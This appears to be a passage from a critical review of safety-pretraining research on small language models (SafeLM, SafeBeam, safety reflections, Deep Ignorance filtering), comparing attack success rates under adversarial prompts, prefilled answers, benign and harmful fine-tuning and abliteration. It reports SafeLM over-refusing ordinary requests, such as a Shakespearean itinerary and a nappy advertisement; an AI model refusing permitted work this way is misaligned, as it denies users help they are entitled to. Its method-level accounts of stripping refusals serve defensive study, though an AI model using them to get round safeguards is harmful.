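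Another explanation is that the filter, with such a low threshold, removes much more than harmful text. An article condemning a massacre contains violence, and a page on how to recognise fraud refers to crimes, so both could score above 0. The model may have needed this kind of disapproving discussion rather than the harmful material itself. The next row of the table fits this explanation well, since adding rephrased text that discusses harmful subjects carefully lowered ASR to 33.6% without restoring the original documents.

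Two missing experiments would help settle this. One would remove only the documents with scores of 4 and 5, which is closer to what a developer worried about dangerous text would do. The other would add the refusals and essays to raw web text. If that also brought ASR down to about 23%, the filtering and the 100 billion tokens of rewriting would have contributed little. The ablation shows that this strict filter did badly on its own and that the full mixture did better, but it doesn't show how much harmful material a model needs to see, if any. Other groups have since made a stronger case for filtering alone.

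The group's comparison with bringing up children also doesn't match its training setup. Maini and colleagues describe their datasets as matching the stages of a child's upbringing and call RefuseWeb the third phase of a curriculum, but the training has no such phases. According to locuslab's model card, refusal training runs "throughout pretraining". The experiments tested what kinds of text to include, and the group studied the order only later.

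### General ability and over-refusal

The average score for general ability barely changed, from 42.8% on raw data to 42.9% with all the data steps. Individual scores shifted slightly in both directions. Accuracy on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, rose from 57.5% to 60.6%, while accuracy on GSM8K fell from 7.0% to 4.7%. Models this small score close to chance on two of the nine benchmarks, so those two could hardly have shown a loss.

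TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, is the most direct check on whether rewriting preserves knowledge. The score was 35.2% after training on raw data and 34.6% after training on harmless text only. Adding the rephrased documents, which should have restored some of the missing facts, lowered it to 33.0%. The differences are small, but they don't support the group's argument that rewriting preserves factual knowledge that filtering would lose.

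The paper contradicts itself on over-refusal. Its introduction mentions "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal", but its results section says that safety pretraining made the model more helpful. The second claim comes from a test of 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, in which GPT-4o-mini judged whether the model helped, refused or did something in between. In their later study, Sam and colleagues saw over-refusal rise slightly with SafeBeam when they introduced the safety data earlier.

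Neither the benchmark table nor the over-refusal chart has a separate result for SafeBeam. The abstract puts the fall to 8.4% next to "no performance degradation on general tasks", but the 8.4% is the attack success rate of a model using SafeBeam, while the benchmark scores come from models trained without the tag. The evidence for unchanged general ability therefore applies to the 23.0% result.

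Other researchers can check much of this with the group's released classifier, datasets and base-model tests. Maini and colleagues say on their project page that all the code is open source, but they list the training code as forthcoming.

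## Does safety learned in pretraining last, and what does it cost?

Models pretrained on safety data keep more of their refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data than models trained to refuse only afterwards. Fine-tuning on deliberately harmful examples still removes most of the protection. Where the comparison is fair, safety pretraining seems to reduce general ability only slightly, but SafeLM refuses too many harmless requests.

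### When should the safety data start?

Maini and colleagues used their safety data from the beginning of pretraining. In January 2026, Sam and colleagues tested whether a later start works better. They trained four 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. One model was given the safety data from the beginning. Two were trained only on harmless text at first, one for 20% of training and the other for 60%, and were given the safety data after that. The fourth was trained only on harmless text throughout.

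With ordinary decoding, which samples each token from the ten most likely, the base models that started at 20% and 60% had the lowest attack success rates. The model trained only on harmless text had the highest. Starting at 20% or 60% also worked best after post-training. After benign fine-tuning on school mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. The paper's abstract recommends starting at 20% to 60%, but its caption for the fine-tuning results favours 0% or 20%. The case for waiting until 60% is therefore weak if someone will fine-tune the model.

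With SafeBeam, the decoding method that avoids text likely to lead to the harmfulness tag, starting at 0% was best at all three stages. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model trained with the tag for longer learns more reliably what the tag marks. In support, they found that a simple classifier using the model's internal activations separated harmful from harmless text most cleanly when the tags had been present from the start.

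But against prompts optimised by automated search to defeat refusals, SafeBeam worked much better with a start at 20% or 60% than at 0%, the opposite of what that explanation predicts. With ordinary decoding, the start time made no noticeable difference to how well these attacks worked.

The start time also changes how much safety data a model is trained on, since a model that starts at 60% gets it for only the last 40% of its training. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that their main effects are "not monotonic", meaning that more safety data did not consistently make a model safer. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that more is always better. But an intermediate amount could still be best, which would produce the same pattern whatever the timing. A cleaner test would give every model the same number of safety tokens and vary only when they appear in training.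 Chance differences between pretraining runs may also contribute to the results, because the error bars appear to come from sampling answers repeatedly, not from repeating the pretraining.

### Does it matter what a model reads last?

All three models given safety data were trained on it until the end of pretraining, so the timing study can't separate the effect of early safety data from that of late safety data. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested this on a smaller scale in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They started with OLMo-2-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model, after it had been trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained it further on 500 million tokens of safety text and 500 million of filtered web text, in one order or the other. The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts.

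Both versions then had the same post-training, first to refuse harmful requests and then on preferences for more helpful answers. The preference training lowered the refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, by 2.6 percentage points if the safety text had come last and by 12.7 points if it had come first. On two other sets, the rate fell by 25.2 and 34.8 points with the safety text last, and by 44.2 and 50.7 points with it first. Models trained on the safety text first did about as badly as models trained without it.

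Training on 500 million tokens of ordinary web text was enough to remove the benefit here, which counts against the Outer Onion Hypothesis that later training hardly changes what a model learned early. Kolter's group uses far more safety data and keeps it in the mixture to the end, so the result doesn't refute their method. But it raises the possibility that much of the benefit comes from the safety data used late in training, which would take fewer resources to provide.

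Adding a little safety text late in pretraining doesn't work for every model, however. When Lu and colleagues added 500 million tokens of it after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, the protection was 9.1 points, but after 4 trillion it was only about 0.5 points. The added text also made the model refuse more harmless requests and lowered its general ability by about 0.9 points. The answers differed at most weakly in harmfulness when scored by a separate classifier, so the lasting effect was mainly a broad tendency to refuse.

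### SafeLM against an ordinary model

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct outside test of SafeLM. It compares SafeLM with SmolLM2, an ordinary model with the same design. The researchers gave both models the same safety post-training, then fine-tuned them on GSM8K and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on four sets of harmful requests. SafeLM's ASR rose from 0.16% to 0.80%, while SmolLM2's rose from 2.58% to 14.16%.

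SafeLM averaged 27.42% on four benchmarks of general ability, compared with 48.00% for SmolLM2. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question, it scored 26.6%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Shang and colleagues treat safety pretraining as the likely cause of the gap between the two models.

But Hugging Face trained SmolLM2 on about 11 trillion tokens, roughly 18 times SafeLM's 600 billion. A model with so much more training would score higher even if neither model had any safety data. When Maini and colleagues gave their models equal training, the safety data made almost no difference to general ability.

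The timing study also found little sign that safety pretraining reduces general ability, although it had no model trained on unfiltered text. The average score was 37.2% with safety data from the start and 36.1% with harmless text only. Most of that difference came from the factual questions in TriviaQA, where the scores were 12.7% and 6.0%. In this study, the rewritten text seems to have restored facts that filtering removed, whereas adding it slightly lowered the TriviaQA score in the group's first experiments.

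The unequal training also complicates the safety result, because a less capable model may produce fewer answers that a judge would count as harmful. The earlier like-for-like comparison, with ASRs of 23.0% and 38.8% after benign fine-tuning, supports the direction of the result but not its size. One known difference between the studies is that Shang and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token, while Kolter's group sampled from several. The evidence suggests that SafeLM's refusals last longer than an ordinary model's, but not that they last 18 times as well.

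### Can other models learn SafeLM's safety?

Shang and colleagues also tried to pass SafeLM's safety on to models with ordinary pretraining. The ordinary model, or student, writes its own continuation of a prompt from the safety datasets. At each position in that text, SafeLM, the teacher, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The quantity that training minimises is

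Σₗ Σᵥ pₗ(v) · log(pₗ(v) / qₗ(v))

where pₗ(v) is the student's probability for token v at position l, and qₗ(v) is the teacher's. Suppose the student gives a harmful word a probability of 0.4 and SafeLM gives it 0.01. That word adds 0.4 × log 40, or about 1.5, to the sum. If both gave it 0.4, it would add nothing. The student is therefore penalised most for favouring words that SafeLM considers very unlikely. Shang and colleagues combined this with ordinary post-training so that the student would keep its other skills.

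They tried this with SmolLM2 and with two larger Llama models from Meta:

| Model | ASR before benign fine-tuning | ASR after benign fine-tuning | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.42% |
| SmolLM2, post-training only | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.00% |
| SmolLM2, taught by SafeLM | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, post-training only | 0.55% | 18.74% | 51.29% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, taught by SafeLM | 1.70% | 11.57% | 51.10% |
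| Llama-3-8B, post-training only | 0.47% | 16.66% | 52.08% |
| Llama-3-8B, taught by SafeLM | 0.44% | 11.86% | 54.51% |

The transfer worked best for SmolLM2, which splits text into the same tokens as SafeLM. It was weaker for the Llama models, and on one of the four sets of requests, the larger Llama did slightly worse than with post-training alone.

The result depended on both the teacher's pretraining and the student learning from text it wrote itself. After fine-tuning, SmolLM2's attack success rate was 15.82% when its teacher had only safety post-training, and 15.47% when it learned from SafeLM's responses instead of its own.

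The student model, SmolLM2, kept its general ability while gaining much of SafeLM's durability, so SafeLM's low benchmark scores are not necessary for its safety. SmolLM2 gained that durability after its pretraining, so although one model may have to go through safety pretraining, others can apparently get part of the benefit later and with less compute.

### Can harmless text teach harmful answers?

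Filtering and rewriting both try to make the training text safe, but Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Safe Data* that a model can work out harmful answers from text that contains none. They show this in a toy medical world with 10,000 invented drugs and 1,500 health outcomes, using models with 135 million parameters.

In this world, "drug B leads to heart failure" counts as harmless, because patients need to know about side effects. The reverse, "heart failure can be caused by drug B", counts as harmful, because it tells someone which drug to use on a victim. One model was pretrained without any of the harmful reverse statements. After post-training, it refused direct requests for such drugs, but it answered 30.6% of them when an attacker manipulated the input, and 43.2% after benign fine-tuning. The model could learn the dangerous facts from the side-effect warnings, and could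 learn to answer questions in reverse from harmless examples, such as which drug lowers blood pressure.

Rewriting did worse. The two rates were 43.0% and 62.0% when the researchers kept the harmful statements but described the outcomes as dangerous. Removing the side-effect warnings as well brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Part of that fall is due to the test itself, because some of the legitimate questions are about side effects.

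The toy world is convincing evidence that harmless data can't guarantee harmless answers. It is a weaker test of Safety Pretraining, because the toy version omits refusals and moral education from pretraining, and the refusals clearly helped in the original ablation. Rewriting is also meant to preserve facts, and in the toy world stating the fact is the harm, so rewriting had little chance of doing well.

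Li and colleagues propose adding "safety reflections" to the pretraining text instead. A small classifier labels each passage of about 100 words as safe or unsafe, and this short label follows the passage. The training text ends after an unsafe passage, so the model learns to stop when its own output becomes harmful. A reflection always applies to what the model has just written, whereas the harmfulness tag appears at random positions and may come before the harmful part. Reflections also work with ordinary decoding. In the toy world, they reduced the two rates to 7.6% and 2.2%.

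They then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of real web text and compared them with SafeLM. When an attacker supplied the opening of the answer, SafeLM produced harmful content in 60.9% of cases, an ordinary model in 64.2%, and the model with reflections in 7.5%. Against optimised prompts, SafeLM did better than the ordinary model on one set of requests (23.6% compared with 35.7%) and slightly worse on another (24.9% compared with 21.2%). The post-training also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, but it gives little reason to expect SafeLM to resist attacks on its input.

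Their ablation suggests that what a model learns in pretraining can disappear if post-training doesn't continue it. With reflections only in pretraining, the model produced harmful content in 65.5% of cases, about the same as with no reflections. Post-training accounted for most of the reduction. With reflections only in post-training, the rate was 17.7%, and including them in pretraining as well lowered it to 7.5%.

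### Harmful fine-tuning and over-refusal

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned SafeLM on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, mixing in about 30 examples from its earlier post-training to limit the damage. SafeLM's ASR rose above 75%, and was still above 60% with SafeBeam. The model with reflections stayed at 7.0%, but only because they also controlled how it ran after fine-tuning. With neither that control nor the added examples, its ASR was 79.5%. So neither method would protect a downloadable model from someone determined to remove its refusals.

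Shang and colleagues report much lower figures for SafeLM under harmful fine-tuning, 23.2% when a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful and 40.8% when two-fifths was. The rest of their data was school mathematics problems, while Li and colleagues' data was almost entirely harmful. The two groups also used different harmful examples, test questions and judges, which can change the result a great deal. After ordinary mathematics fine-tuning, for instance, the SmolLM2 model taught by SafeLM had an ASR of 5.16% on the four usual sets of requests but 21.4% on the questions from the harmful fine-tuning experiment. The two sets of results are compatible, and both show that SafeLM's protection weakens under harmful fine-tuning.

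*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025), co-authored by Goyal of Kolter's group, tested a different kind of tampering, which edits a model's internal activations to suppress refusals. It found that models trained with several safety measures combined were the most resistant.

SafeLM also refuses some harmless requests. Li and colleagues rated 88.7% of its responses to 300 ordinary requests as helpful, compared with 93.7% for their ordinary model and 96.0% for the model with reflections. SafeLM refused to write a Shakespearean itinerary for a trip to Japan, calling the style culturally inappropriate, and refused to write an advertisement for nappies because it involved a product for children.

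On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, SafeLM scored 13.1% and the ordinary model 27.4%. Li and colleagues also attribute this lower score to over-refusal, although differences in post-training may have contributed. Safety data in pretraining may not cause the refusals, because in the timing study, models given safety data earlier complied slightly more often with harmless requests under ordinary decoding.

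### Not knowing and refusing

Kolter's group found that training only on harmless text made a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) got a much better result from filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, but they wanted a model that lacked certain hazardous biological knowledge, whether or not it would refuse requests for it.

They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list of hazardous topics, about 8% of the main pretraining documents. A milder version used a classifier to keep harmless documents that the stricter filter would have removed from the later part of training. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training and caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

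The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about the hazardous topics when given no list of options. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back. The models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps is not very many for a serious attacker, but think finding enough good data could be a real obstacle.

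O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from Maini and colleagues, and the filtered ones didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. They suggest that this is because filtering works for knowledge but not for propensities (tendencies to behave in a certain way). A laboratory technique depends on precise facts that appear in few documents, so removing those documents can leave a model unable to explain it. But writing a threatening letter takes little more than a command of ordinary language, which no practical filter could remove, so the model has to learn to refuse.

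This distinction is still a hypothesis, but it explains most of the apparent conflict between filtering and rewriting. Rewriting can teach a model to treat a subject responsibly, but it can't make the model ignorant of the facts because it keeps them in the text. Filtering can, if it also removes the harmless-looking text from which the model could work them out. In the toy medical world, removing only the harmful statements left the same facts in the side-effect warnings.

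When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant scientific passage in the prompt, models trained on filtered data could still use it to answer questions, as a model with a search tool might. Adding circuit breaking, a post-training method from Zou, Kolter and others that disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen topics, largely prevented this. No combination of defences that O'Brien's team tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the missing information.
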